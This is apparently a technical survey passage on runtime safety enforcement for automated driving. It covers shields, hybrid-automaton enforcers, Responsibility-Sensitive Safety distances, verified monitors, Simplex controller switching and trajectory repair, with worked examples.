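The size of a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a single shield for a ten-car platoon is impractical. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute a separate shield for each car. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which it must keep between 0 and 200 metres.

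Such a shield can be computed in isolation only for the last car. Every other car can be hit from behind, and in the model a collision stops both cars permanently. A stopped car cannot control the gap ahead of it, so no strategy of its own guarantees the rule. The shields are therefore computed one at a time, from the back of the platoon to the front. The last car's shield guarantees that it will not hit the car ahead, the computation for that next car can assume this guarantee, and so on. In two case studies, this reduced the computing time from hours to seconds, and the cars do not need to communicate while driving.

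Each guarantee depends on those of the cars further back, so if a human driver without a shield joins the end of the platoon, the assumption behind the first guarantee fails and none of the guarantees can be relied on. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the method also requires that no two cars rely on each other. Cars in a single lane meet this requirement, but two cars that merge into the same gap may each depend on the other to give way. The paper's own method instead searches for a set of local rules, one for each agent, that together imply the rule for the whole group.

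## Acting between control cycles when speed and distance change continuously

All clocks of a timed automaton advance at the same rate, but the gap to the car ahead changes at the rate $v_f-v$, the difference between the two cars' speeds, which changes when either car accelerates or brakes. If a car at 19.4 m/s follows one at 13.9 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5.5 metres every second. A VDTA receives readings only at ticks, so an enforcer needs the equations of motion to act at the moment the gap reaches a limit.

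### Safety hybrid automata

Sarwar and colleagues therefore write the rule as a hybrid automaton, a tuple $(\mathit{Loc},\mathit{Var},\mathit{Flow},\mathit{Init},\Sigma,\mathit{Edge},\mathit{Inv})$. It has locations, real-valued variables, starting values, actions, and transitions with guards and resets. $\mathit{Flow}$ assigns each location a set of differential equations for the variables. $\mathit{Inv}$ assigns each location an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays there. A timed automaton is the special case in which every variable grows at rate 1.

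A safety hybrid automaton adds a trap location, called Sink, and a transition named *fail* that leads to it from every other location. All other locations are accepting. In a thermostat, for example, the variable is the temperature and the locations are modes of operation. If the rule is to keep the temperature between 15 and 25 degrees, *fail* occurs when the temperature leaves that range.

For adaptive cruise control, the variables are the gap $d$, the speed $v$ and the acceleration $a$. As time passes, they follow

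$$\dot d = v_f - v,\qquad \dot v = a.$$

The automaton has five operating locations, including one each for accelerating, cruising and decelerating. In the published trace, the car may accelerate only while the gap is above 100 metres, and it may cruise until the gap falls to 70 metres. At each tick, the controller sends either a command or a stutter, which is an event that continues the previous command.

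### The five cases in the cruise-control trace

At each tick, the enforcer checks the controller's event. It then calculates how the variables will change until the next tick and acts if an invariant would fail before then. The enforcer may release more events than it receives, and its soundness condition covers every instant between ticks. The trace includes all five cases of the algorithm.

| Situation | What the enforcer does | Where it occurs |
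|---|---|---|
| Invariant holds, guard of the new command holds | forwards the command | acceleration at 2 s and 3 s |
| Invariant holds, guard of the new command fails | sends a stutter and stores the command | acceleration at 1 s and 9 s |
| Invariant fails, guard of the stored command holds | sends the stored command | acceleration at 1.29 s |
| Invariant fails, guard of the stored command fails | discards it and inserts a permitted command | deceleration at 10.67 s |
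| Invariant fails, no command stored | inserts a permitted command | cruise at 5.22 s |

The car starts at 10 m/s, slower than the lead car's constant 50 km/h (13.89 m/s), so the initial gap of 95 metres grows at first. After 1 second the gap is 98.9 metres, still too short for the car to accelerate, so the enforcer stores the controller's command. It releases the command at 1.29 seconds, when the gap reaches 100 metres.

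By second 5 the car has reached 18.72 m/s and accelerates at 3 m/s², and the gap is down to 101.11 metres. The gap reaches 100 metres after a further $s$ seconds, where

$$101.11 - 4.83\,s - 1.5\,s^2 = 100,$$

which gives $s\approx 0.22$. The enforcer inserts a cruise command at 5.22 seconds, and the speed stays at 19.38 m/s. At second 9, with a gap of 79.17 metres, the enforcer holds back the last acceleration command. At 10.67 seconds the gap reaches 70 metres and the enforcer inserts a deceleration of 1 m/s². When the trace ends at second 15, the car is 55.56 metres behind the lead car and only 1.15 m/s faster. Without the enforcer, the gap would fall to 10 metres after about 14.4 seconds, if the last acceleration command adds 1 m/s² as the first one did. (The published table lists a gap of 9.15 metres at second 7, which would violate the rule, but the neighbouring values show that it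 should be about 90.15.)

Storing commands carries a risk that does not appear in the trace, because the algorithm sets no expiry time for a stored command and does not delete it when the controller later sends a different one. The enforcer could therefore release an acceleration command long after the controller has stopped requesting acceleration. The release would satisfy the automaton, but the car would speed up when it should not.

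### Measured time and the gain from acting between ticks

The ticks in this example are one second apart. With the same 100-metre limit, an enforcer that could act only at ticks would correct the acceleration at 6 seconds instead of 5.22 seconds. By then the car would be moving at 21.7 m/s instead of 19.4 m/s, and the gap would be about a metre shorter. With ticks of 100 ms, the enforcer would act at 5.3 seconds, when the car would be only 0.24 m/s faster than at 5.22 seconds. Acting between ticks therefore matters most when sampling is slow. A tick-based enforcer can also check one tick ahead and intervene early, but some of these interventions will be unnecessary.

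The mean response time was 4.67 ms per event on a 1.6 GHz Intel Core i5 processor. This is less than 0.5% of the one-second tick and would be less than 5% of a 100 ms tick. Sarwar and colleagues consider the overhead negligible, but they don't report the longest response time or how much the time varies between events.

The trace shows that each branch of the algorithm can work and that the enforcer can correct this particular faulty controller. It doesn't show how often the enforcer would interfere with a good controller. The lead car also never changes speed. Nor does the trace test a near-collision, because if the car kept decelerating at 1 m/s² until it matched the lead car's speed, the gap would never fall below about 54.9 metres.

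### Enforceability and decidable subclasses

According to Sarwar and colleagues, a rule is enforceable exactly when every state inside an invariant has an action that leads to another such state:

$$\forall \ell\neq\mathit{Sink}\ \ \forall \nu\in\mathit{Inv}(\ell)\ \ \exists a\neq\mathit{fail}:\quad (\ell,\nu)\xrightarrow{\ a\ }(\ell',\nu'),\quad \ell'\neq\mathit{Sink},\ \nu'\in\mathit{Inv}(\ell').$$

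Every location has a stutter transition back to itself that is always available, so this condition, taken literally, excludes nothing. Leaving out the stutter only partly fixes this. Suppose the invariant for braking is $d>10$. A car that is 10.5 metres behind the lead car and 15 m/s faster can still switch to braking, so it satisfies the condition. But braking at 6 m/s², it would close $15^2/12=18.75$ metres before the speeds matched, so it crashes.

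A timed shield would rule out such states by solving a game in advance. The algorithm here picks any command whose guard holds, so the engineer has to build the braking distance into the guards and invariants. The short correctness proof also assumes that the inserted command returns the car to a safe state.

To calculate how the variables evolve and which transitions are available, the enforcer has to solve reachability problems that are undecidable for hybrid automata in general. Sarwar and colleagues restrict their method to subclasses for which these problems are solvable. They name three:

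- timed automata;
- initialised rectangular automata, in which each variable's rate stays within fixed bounds, and any transition that changes the bounds also resets the variable;
- time-bounded monotonic linear hybrid automata, in which each variable only grows or only shrinks and the analysis covers a limited period.

The cruise-control automaton belongs to none of them, because the rate of change of $d$ depends on $v$, and the gap first grows and then shrinks. The example still works because the enforcer follows a single trajectory from known values, which is a parabola under constant acceleration. If the measurements were uncertain, the enforcer would have to follow a set of trajectories, which is harder. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors and more general dynamics for future work.

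### The speed-distance curve

To choose the guards and invariants, Sarwar and colleagues calculate the highest safe speed for each gap:

$$V_{\text{safe}}=\sqrt{V_f^2+2K(d-S_d)}.$$

Here $S_d=10$ metres is the required gap, $V_f$ is the lead car's speed and $K$, given as $-6$ m/s², is the braking limit. With a negative $K$, the safe speed would fall as the gap grew, and beyond about 26 metres the formula would require the square root of a negative number. $K$ must therefore be the magnitude of the deceleration, 6 m/s².

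The formula is still not the one that follows from a lead car at constant speed. In that case only the relative speed $v-v_f$ has to reach zero before the gap shrinks to 10 metres. This requires $(v-v_f)^2\leq 2\cdot 6\cdot(d-10)$, so the highest safe speed is

$$v_f+\sqrt{2\cdot 6\cdot(d-10)}.$$

This is always at least as high as $V_{\text{safe}}$. The published formula is exactly right for a different situation, in which the lead car brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² and the following car starts braking equally hard at the same instant. The lead car then travels $v_f^2/12$ metres and the follower $v^2/12$, and the final gap is at least 10 metres if

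$$d+\frac{v_f^2}{12}-\frac{v^2}{12}\geq 10.$$

Solving for $v$ gives $V_{\text{safe}}$.

*Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Li and Sifakis, 2020) uses a stricter rule, which requires the full stopping distance to fit into the free space ahead, so the car stays safe even if the lead car stops instantly. The table compares the highest safe speeds under the three assumptions when the lead car initially drives at 13.89 m/s. The following car brakes at 6 m/s² without delay and must keep a gap of at least 10 metres.

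| Gap | Lead car keeps its speed | Lead car brakes at 6 m/s² (published formula) | Lead car stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 24.8 m/s | 17.7 m/s | 11.0 m/s |
| 30 m | 29.4 m/s | 20.8 m/s | 15.5 m/s |
| 40 m | 32.9 m/s | 23.5 m/s | 19.0 m/s |

The published curve offers some protection against a braking lead car, but only if the follower reacts immediately. Suppose the follower drives on the curve at 23.5 m/s with a gap of 40 metres, and the lead car brakes at 6 m/s². With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the final gap is about 7.6 metres, which breaks the rule. With a delay of one second, the length of a tick in the example, the cars collide. They also collide if the follower can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit in Sarwar and colleagues' motivating example, because it needs 92 metres to stop and has only 56.

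In the trace, the car stays far from the curve. At 19.38 m/s the curve permits a gap of 25 metres, but the enforcer starts slowing the car at 70 metres. This margin would help if the lead car braked, provided the enforcer detected the braking. Its equation for the gap treats the lead car's speed, $v_f$, as constant, so its prediction is wrong as soon as the lead car brakes. Sarwar and colleagues describe the enforcer as observing the surroundings at every tick, but their pseudocode reads these inputs only once, before the loop. An implementation has to update the gap and the lead car's speed at every tick, and between ticks it should assume that the lead car may brake.

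### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) includes both the reaction time and a braking lead car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. They consider a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$ in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ for the response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The minimum safe gap is

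$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ means $\max(x,0)$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during the response time, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

At second 9 of the cruise-control trace, the speeds are 19.38 and 13.89 m/s. With a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking at 3 m/s² for the rear car and 6 m/s² for the front car, the formula gives

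$$19.38+1.5+\frac{22.38^2}{6}-\frac{13.89^2}{12}\approx 88.3\ \text{m}.$$

This only prevents a collision. Keeping 10 metres in reserve requires a gap of 98.3 metres. The actual gap is 79.2 metres, so under these assumptions the situation is already dangerous.

When a situation becomes dangerous, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may still accelerate within its limit during the response time. After that, it must brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not start moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive dangerous periods that the rear car never hits the front car, as long as the front car brakes no harder than assumed and doesn't reverse. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out that these responses can be harsh because the rule ignores comfort and fuel consumption.

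RSS also avoids the earlier conflict between braking for an obstacle and not braking in front of a close follower. In a single lane, it makes only the rear car responsible for the gap. Each car ahead therefore puts an upper limit on the rear car's acceleration, and the rear car can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that contradictions could arise if a front car also had to accelerate away from a fast follower.

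The safe distance depends heavily on the parameters. If the rear car can rely on braking at 5 m/s² instead of 3, the distance falls from 88.3 metres to 54.9. Assuming instead that the front car can stop instantly raises it to 104.4 metres. A rear car cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake, and very cautious values would disrupt normal traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which simply applying the RSS requirements led to excessive gaps and less efficient traffic.

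A car's braking ability can also change during a journey. In *Safe and Protected*, Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026) warn that fixed limits give a false impression of safety when the car loses some of its braking power. They use information from the vehicle's protection mechanisms to predict such a loss and adjust the RSS parameters in advance. A separate unit checks the rules at runtime and triggers the response, using less than 1% of the platform's processing capacity.

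The RSS formula can fail when the rear car brakes harder than the front car, a case that Hoffmann and colleagues say other researchers have addressed. Suppose a car at 30 m/s follows one at 20 m/s, and both brake with no reaction time, the rear car at 6 m/s² and the front car at 3 m/s². The formula compares only their stopping points and gives a safe distance of 8.3 metres. But the rear car needs 16.7 metres to slow to the front car's speed without hitting it, so at 8.3 metres they collide while both are still moving.

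### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for proving properties of programs that contain differential equations. The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every possible run of program $\alpha$. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in dL. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X to prove that the RSS distance is safe and that if the cars start any closer, some behaviour that RSS allows leads to a collision.

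Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved the absence of collisions for a car on a single straight lane with one other car. They addressed the same highway case study as the Asmeta enforcer of Bombarda and colleagues. Their model repeats four steps:

1. The other car picks any acceleration within its limits.
2. The car's own controller picks an acceleration, or skips its turn if it last ran less than $T$ seconds ago.
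3. A car that has stopped or reached the speed limit has its acceleration set to zero if it would otherwise reverse or exceed the limit.
4. Both cars move according to their differential equations until the next event.

The model requires only that the controller run at least once every $T$ seconds, so the time between runs can vary. The proof shows that every control cycle preserves an invariant that guarantees safety, so it holds for journeys of any length. It also holds for all parameter values within the model's constraints.

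The controller must check each acceleration before using it. Let $b$ be the braking the car can always rely on, $B$ the hardest braking of the car ahead, and $v_o$ that car's speed. If the car is still moving after $T$ seconds of acceleration $a\geq -b$, the gap between the cars must exceed

$$\frac{v^2}{2b}+\left(1+\frac ab\right)\left(vT+\frac{aT^2}{2}\right)-\frac{v_o^2}{2B}.$$

With $a$ at its maximum and $T=\rho$, this equals the RSS distance. Unlike the RSS formula, it uses the acceleration the controller has chosen, so a gentler command may pass where a stronger one fails. At second 9 of the cruise-control trace, with the same parameters as before and the 10-metre reserve, accelerating at 3 m/s² requires a gap of 98.3 metres and cruising requires 75.9. The gap is 79.2 metres, so the controller may cruise but not accelerate at 3 m/s². Sarwar and colleagues' enforcer makes the same decision.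 At second 10 the gap is 73.8 metres, and this controller would have to brake, while Sarwar and colleagues' enforcer waits until 10.67 seconds.

### From the proof to a runtime monitor

The proof covers the model's controller, but the car may run a neural network. A method called ModelPlex turns the verified model into an arithmetic formula that relates the values before a control decision to those after it. If the measured values satisfy the formula, the verified controller could have made the same decision, so the proof applies to that decision. The theorem proving happens before deployment, and the car only has to evaluate the formula.

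Strauss and Mitsch tested an RSS monitor of this kind on a faulty controller that accelerated for one step too long, and the monitor raised an alarm while braking could still have prevented the collision. Anyone reusing the monitor should check its signs, because the printed branch for dangerous situations requires the front car's acceleration to be at least $+a_{\text{max,brake}}$, although RSS allows any value down to $-a_{\text{max,brake}}$. A monitor copied as printed would raise an alarm whenever the front car braked in such a situation.

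Prebet and colleagues used their formula to control a neural network that chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. One version replaces an unsafe choice with braking. The other, a shield, picks the most probable safe action. They ran each version through 1,000 simulations in which the car ahead made an emergency stop. The unmonitored network crashed in 99.6% of them, and neither protected version crashed. The average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47.

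The network's training had included little emergency braking, because the simulator's standard traffic seldom brakes that hard. Prebet and colleagues trained a second network with frequent emergency stops, and it completed 1,000 random test runs without a crash. But a verification program found 11,059 regions of inputs for which this network could make an unsafe choice. Simulations started from representative points in these regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking lead car.

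The simulator also differed from the model in ways that affect the guarantee. In the case study's original networks, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s could therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating towards a new target of 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues trained their networks with direct acceleration commands to avoid this. The shield normally checks that the surroundings behave as the model predicts, but this check would have switched the shield off most of the time. They reduced it to a test of whether the proof covered the current state.

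In 40 of the simulations with a braking lead car, the second network's car crashed even though it made an emergency stop. The proof rules out such crashes, but they occurred because the simulator approximates continuous motion in small time steps. They disappeared with smaller steps.

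## Switching controllers and repairing planned paths

An enforcer that corrects single commands leaves the original controller running. The same fault can recur at the next tick, and the mixture of original and corrected commands may not produce a sensible manoeuvre. The system can instead switch to a different controller until the danger has passed. If the fault is in the planned trajectory, a program can also correct the trajectory before the control module turns it into commands.

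### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for switching controllers, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new, complex controllers safely and updating control software while the system ran. A decision module chooses between two controllers. One performs well, but nobody has fully verified it. It may be a neural network, complex control software or even a human pilot, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes. The other is verified and continuously computes a safe command, so one is ready whenever the module switches. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor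 can still step in.

The module therefore has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this condition using recoverable states. These resemble the drone enforcer's enforceable states, but the safe controller alone must be able to keep the system in them. For a car braking towards a stationary obstacle, the limit is its stopping distance, which is 33.3 m at a speed of 20 m/s and a deceleration of 6 m/s².

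A module that waited until this limit could switch too late, because the unverified controller may accelerate for a full tick between checks. A common remedy is to shrink the recoverable region by the largest possible change in state during one tick. With ticks of 0.1 s and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², the module must switch if the distance is below about 36.4 m. This is the RSS distance for a stationary car ahead, with a response time of one tick.

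The module can also compute the set of positions the car could reach, as in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*. If this set overlaps an obstacle, or the set that another vehicle could reach, the module switches to a controller optimised to avoid collisions. Predicting positions takes more computation at each tick, but it lets the module distinguish an obstacle beside the road from one in the car's path.

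### Returning control

After a switch, the module must decide when the unverified controller may drive again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes returning control once the system is safe and stable. If the same distance limit governed both switches, a car near that limit could change controllers every few ticks, accelerating under one and braking under the other. A stricter condition for returning control, such as a distance of more than 50 m for ten ticks in a row, prevents this, and a timed automaton can express it with one clock. Until the condition is met, the safe controller stays in charge even if the unverified one would send good commands. Simplex therefore does not meet the event-by-event transparency condition of the editing enforcers.

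In some designs, only a person can restore automated driving after an emergency stop. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, built for a parcel delivery vehicle. A state machine selects one of five modes: fully autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, remote manual driving, manual driving from inside the vehicle, and emergency stop. It triggers the emergency stop if the LiDAR detects an obstacle in a zone around the vehicle or the camera image is too blurred. The zone grows with speed and follows the steering angle.

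In one delivery scenario, the vehicle makes an emergency stop on a narrow stretch of road because the road's edges lie inside the zone it must keep clear. A remote safety driver looks at the sensor data and selects limited autonomous driving, which lowers the speed and shrinks the zone so that the vehicle can pass. When leaves cover the camera, the remote driver cannot fix the problem and has to ask the postman to remove them.

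Aniculaesei and colleagues tried the design on a model car and a full-size vehicle. They drove the full-size vehicle towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and tuned the zone until the vehicle always stopped at least 1 metre short. This shows that the design can work on real hardware, but they did not measure failure rates, and the braking distance at 72 km/h is 13 times that at 20 km/h.

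### Runtime interchange on a model racing car

Pearce and colleagues wrote their VDTA policies for an F1/10, a small racing car that drives around a square track. Other researchers had trained and verified a neural network to steer the car away from the walls, always at full throttle, but had not trained it to handle pedestrians or other cars. Pearce and colleagues added more controllers and arranged them in three groups instead of retraining and reverifying the network.

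| Group | Steering | Speed | Nearest object at which it may drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | neural network | full throttle | more than 1.2 units away |
| Cautious | neural network | distance controller | between 0.6 and 1.2 units away |
| Stopping | swerving heuristic | linear braking | at most 1.2 units away |

The distance is the smallest LiDAR reading in the central 41.5 degrees of the scan. Each group has its own policy. A reading of 1.2 units or less moves the normal policy to a non-accepting location and resets its clock, and the policy returns only after six clear readings in a row. The stopping policy is the exact opposite of the normal policy. The cautious policy also rejects any acceleration too high to avoid a crash, and after a reading below 0.6 units it requires six readings above 0.6.

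A program called the manager repeats four steps at every tick:

1. It reads the sensors and suspends each group whose policy this input would take to a trap location.
2. It runs the remaining groups on the input.
3. It rejects each output that does not take its group's policy to an accepting location.
4. It releases one of the remaining outputs and updates the policies.

A reading above 1.2 units could corrupt the distance controller's internal state, so the manager suspends the controller and freezes that state until the readings are suitable again.

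Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car and then leaves the track.

| Tick | Nearest object | Clock of the normal policy | Groups that may drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | not in use | normal |
| 2 | 1.1 | reset to 0 | cautious, stopping |
| 3 | 0.5 | reset to 0 | stopping |
| 4 to 8 | above 1.2 | counts from 1 to 5 | stopping |
| 9 | above 1.2 | reaches 6 | normal |

A VDTA increments its clock before testing the guard, so the sixth clear reading, at tick 9, restores the normal group. Another reading of 1.2 units or less at any tick from 4 to 8 would have restarted the count.

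At tick 2, two groups qualify if the cautious group commands a safe acceleration. The published algorithm chooses between them nondeterministically. An engineer would want to specify a preference, because a car that always chose the stopping group would stop when it could have followed the car ahead.

At ticks 4 to 8 the path is clear, but the normal policy is still counting and the cautious group may not drive at distances above 1.2 units, so only the stopping group is left. The car therefore brakes for five more ticks after the pedestrian has gone. Under the published policies, the car also brakes like this when a vehicle it has been following pulls away. A fourth group with moderate throttle could cover the waiting time.

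In this design, the released output has to satisfy only one of the policies, whereas an enforcer built from a product automaton has to satisfy all of them. Because the normal and stopping policies are opposites, one of them always accepts, so the manager always has an option. But the stopping policy does not restrict its group's commands, so whether the car stops in time depends entirely on the braking controller.

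Pearce and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each combination of cars and pedestrians. They don't describe driving a physical car, so the trials were presumably simulated. Without pedestrians, no car crashed in either version.

| Cars | Pedestrians | Crash rate with the original controller | Crash rate with interchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 53.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 44.4% | 0% |
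| 2 | 2 | 70.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 58.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 85.5% | 0.6% |

In most of the remaining crashes, a pedestrian walked into a car. The improvement is large, but much of it must come from adding brakes, because the original car always drove at full throttle. A comparison with a single hand-written controller that can also brake and swerve would show how much the switching contributes.

With pedestrians on the track, the normal group drove 81% to 90% of the time, and the car changed modes in at most 1.6% of cycles. The manager added an average of 2.2% to the controllers' processor cycles. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of policies. Going from 100,000 to 400,000 copies of the three policies made the program take four times as long.

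Pearce and colleagues name two open problems. Their approach requires the engineer to know every operating mode in advance, and it has no method for adding policies to an existing manager.

### Lane changes and whole missions

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies Simplex to lane changes in dense traffic. The system, Simplex-Drive, combines an unverified deep reinforcement learning agent with a safe controller that uses velocity obstacles, the sets of velocities that would lead to a collision with a nearby vehicle. A verified unit monitors the situation and switches between the two controllers. Chen and colleagues give a formal proof of correctness and report that in simulation the system always stayed safe without losing performance, even when the agent's choices would have led out of the safe states.

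A car can avoid every collision and still fail to do its job, for example by skipping a required stop. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, check high-level commands for this as well. A mission consists of checkpoints, a goal, restricted regions and a fuel budget. Let $\mathcal S_p$ be the states with enough distance to other vehicles, enough time before a possible collision and enough margin to the road edge. Let $\mathcal S_m$ be the states from which the car can still complete the mission. The monitor predicts the next $H$ steps and accepts a command only if

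$$(\hat x_{t+k},\hat z_{t+k})\in \mathcal S_p\cap\mathcal S_m\qquad\text{for } k=1,\dots,H,$$

where $\hat x$ is the predicted state of the vehicle and $\hat z$ the predicted progress of the mission. Otherwise, a fallback controller keeps the lane and slows down. The set $\mathcal S_m$ plays the same role as the live states of an automaton.

Tsai and Hariri tested this in highway-env, a highway simulator. They injected faults that made the planner skip checkpoints, drive through restricted regions or waste the budget. They ran each method on 108 missions.

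| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per mission | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 44% | 0% | 0 | 0 ms |
| Check of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 | 0.003 ms |
| Simplex, adapted from Simplex-Drive | 44% | 0% | 1.4 | 12.2 ms |
| Prediction of safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 | 0.08 ms |

Simplex's zero is expected, because its monitor has no information about checkpoints or fuel. The check of the current state is the more informative comparison. It detected 41% of the faults but completed no more missions than the unprotected planner, because it often intervened too late to save the mission. Looking four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52% to 72%, but looking six or eight steps ahead raised it only to 73%.

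The monitor also worked when a pretrained neural network issued the commands. The network completed 28% of 36 missions alone and 75% with the monitor.

The fallback controller was the weak point. In all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the monitor had activated the fallback, and in 24 the car also violated platform safety. A Simplex design is supposed to prevent such violations by verifying the safe controller and switching to it while the state is still recoverable, but Tsai and Hariri offer no proof that their fallback meets these conditions.

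The figures for needless interventions are much weaker evidence. In runs without injected faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, with no clear trend as the horizon grew. The average numbers of fallbacks and completed missions are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each setting had only six runs.

### Overriding a highway agent's manoeuvres

Bombarda and colleagues also work with highway-env. They keep the driving agent but override its choice of manoeuvre. In each cycle, the pretrained agent chooses to speed up, slow down, continue or change lanes. The enforcer, an abstract state machine written with the Asmeta tools, compares the gap to the car ahead with the RSS distance. If the gap is too short, it selects "slow down". Optional rules select "speed up" when the gap is much longer than necessary and move the car to the right-hand lane when that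 lane is free.

Before the simulations, Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to prove properties of the rules, for example that a gap below the RSS distance always leads to "slow down". This proves that the enforcer reacts as intended, but not that the reaction prevents a collision. Prebet and colleagues found that the equivalent action in this case study only lowers a target speed, so the car may brake less than RSS assumes.

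The simulations covered 24 configurations, with 50 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds each. The car crashed in 210 of 400 runs without the enforcer and in one of 800 runs with it. However, 200 of the 210 crashes involved agents that had been rewarded for crashing during training, which crashed in all 200 of their unprotected runs. The ordinary agents crashed in 10 of 200 unprotected runs, all on the three-lane highway, and in none of 400 protected runs. The enforcer can evidently restrain a hostile controller, but its benefit for an ordinary one is much smaller than it appears from the totals.

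The only crash with the enforcer occurred on the three-lane highway, at one decision per second. The simulator reports only the four closest vehicles ahead, and the nearest car in the same lane was not among them until the agent overtook a vehicle in another lane. The crash did not recur at two decisions per second, even in 50 additional runs.

The same limit on observations makes the lane rule risky. The enforcer treats the right-hand lane as free if the car would have no vehicle ahead of it there, without checking for vehicles alongside or approaching from behind. The rule also takes precedence over braking, so when the gap ahead is too short and the lane counts as free, the enforcer changes lanes instead of slowing down.

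The distances travelled show that a crash count alone is a poor measure of safe driving. On a single lane with one decision per second, the ordinary agent covered an average of 0.97 km per 100-second run without the enforcer. With the most cautious rule, which always assumes that the car ahead is stopped and the car behind it is at maximum speed, it covered 0.08 km. The agent tends to slow to a standstill when it has no car in view, and the enforcer is inactive in that situation. These runs were free of crashes, but a car standing on a real motorway would be in danger. With the rule for speeding up, the distance rose to 1.44 km, still without a crash.

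That rule also makes the enforcer less transparent, because it overrides slow but safe choices. Across all protected configurations, the enforcer changed between 15% and 63% of decisions. In the slowest configuration, it took about 6 seconds per run of 200 decisions, or roughly 30 ms per decision. That delay fits easily into a half-second cycle but would take up almost a third of a 100 ms tick.

### Repairing the planned trajectory

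Traffic laws often concern several seconds of driving, and by the time a single command breaks one, it may be too late to comply smoothly. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks the planned trajectory. The system sits between the modules of Baidu Apollo and treats the planner and the control module as black boxes. It combines the planned trajectory with the predicted movements of other road users and the predicted traffic lights, then computes the plan's robustness, the margin by which it satisfies a traffic rule written in STL.

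If the robustness is at or below a threshold $\theta$, REDriver changes the plan. The aim is to gain as much robustness as possible for each unit of change:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \frac{\rho(\varphi,\pi')-\rho(\varphi,\pi)}{|\gamma'-\gamma|+|\zeta'-\zeta|}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the original trace, $\gamma$ is the planned trajectory, $\zeta$ is the control commands, and primes mark the changed versions. In practice, REDriver finds the first moment when the robustness falls to the threshold. It then computes how strongly each variable at that moment affects the robustness, and changes the controllable variable with the largest effect.

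This calculation needs derivatives, but robustness uses minimum and maximum, which have kinks. Sun and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations. For the maximum they use

$$\widetilde{\max}(x_1,\dots,x_m)=\frac1a\ln\sum_{i=1}^m e^{a x_i},\qquad a=10.$$

The larger $a$ is, the closer the result is to the true maximum.

### A red light in the plan

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a car approaching a traffic light. At a red light, a car that is not turning right and is within 2 metres of the stop line or the junction must slow to below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds. The stop line and the junction are both 44 metres ahead. The robustness up to each moment is the remaining distance minus 2 metres, until the plan crosses the line on red.

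| Time | Planned position | Distance to the stop line | Predicted light | Robustness so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 44 m | green | 42 |
| 2 s | 13.34 m | 30.66 m | yellow | 28.66 |
| 4 s | 24.83 m | 19.17 m | yellow | 17.17 |
| 6 s | 35.85 m | 8.15 m | yellow | 6.15 |
| 8 s | 44.75 m | −0.75 m | red | 0 (violated) |

With a threshold of 10, REDriver acts on the waypoint at 6 seconds. The distances to the stop line and to the junction each have a derivative of 0.5, and the speed has almost none. The required change is

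$$\delta=\frac{\theta-\rho}{0.5}=\frac{10-6.15}{0.5}=7.7\ \text{m},$$

so REDriver moves the waypoint back from 35.85 to 28.15 metres. The robustness up to that moment rises to 13.85, more than the target of 10, because moving the car increases both distances at once.

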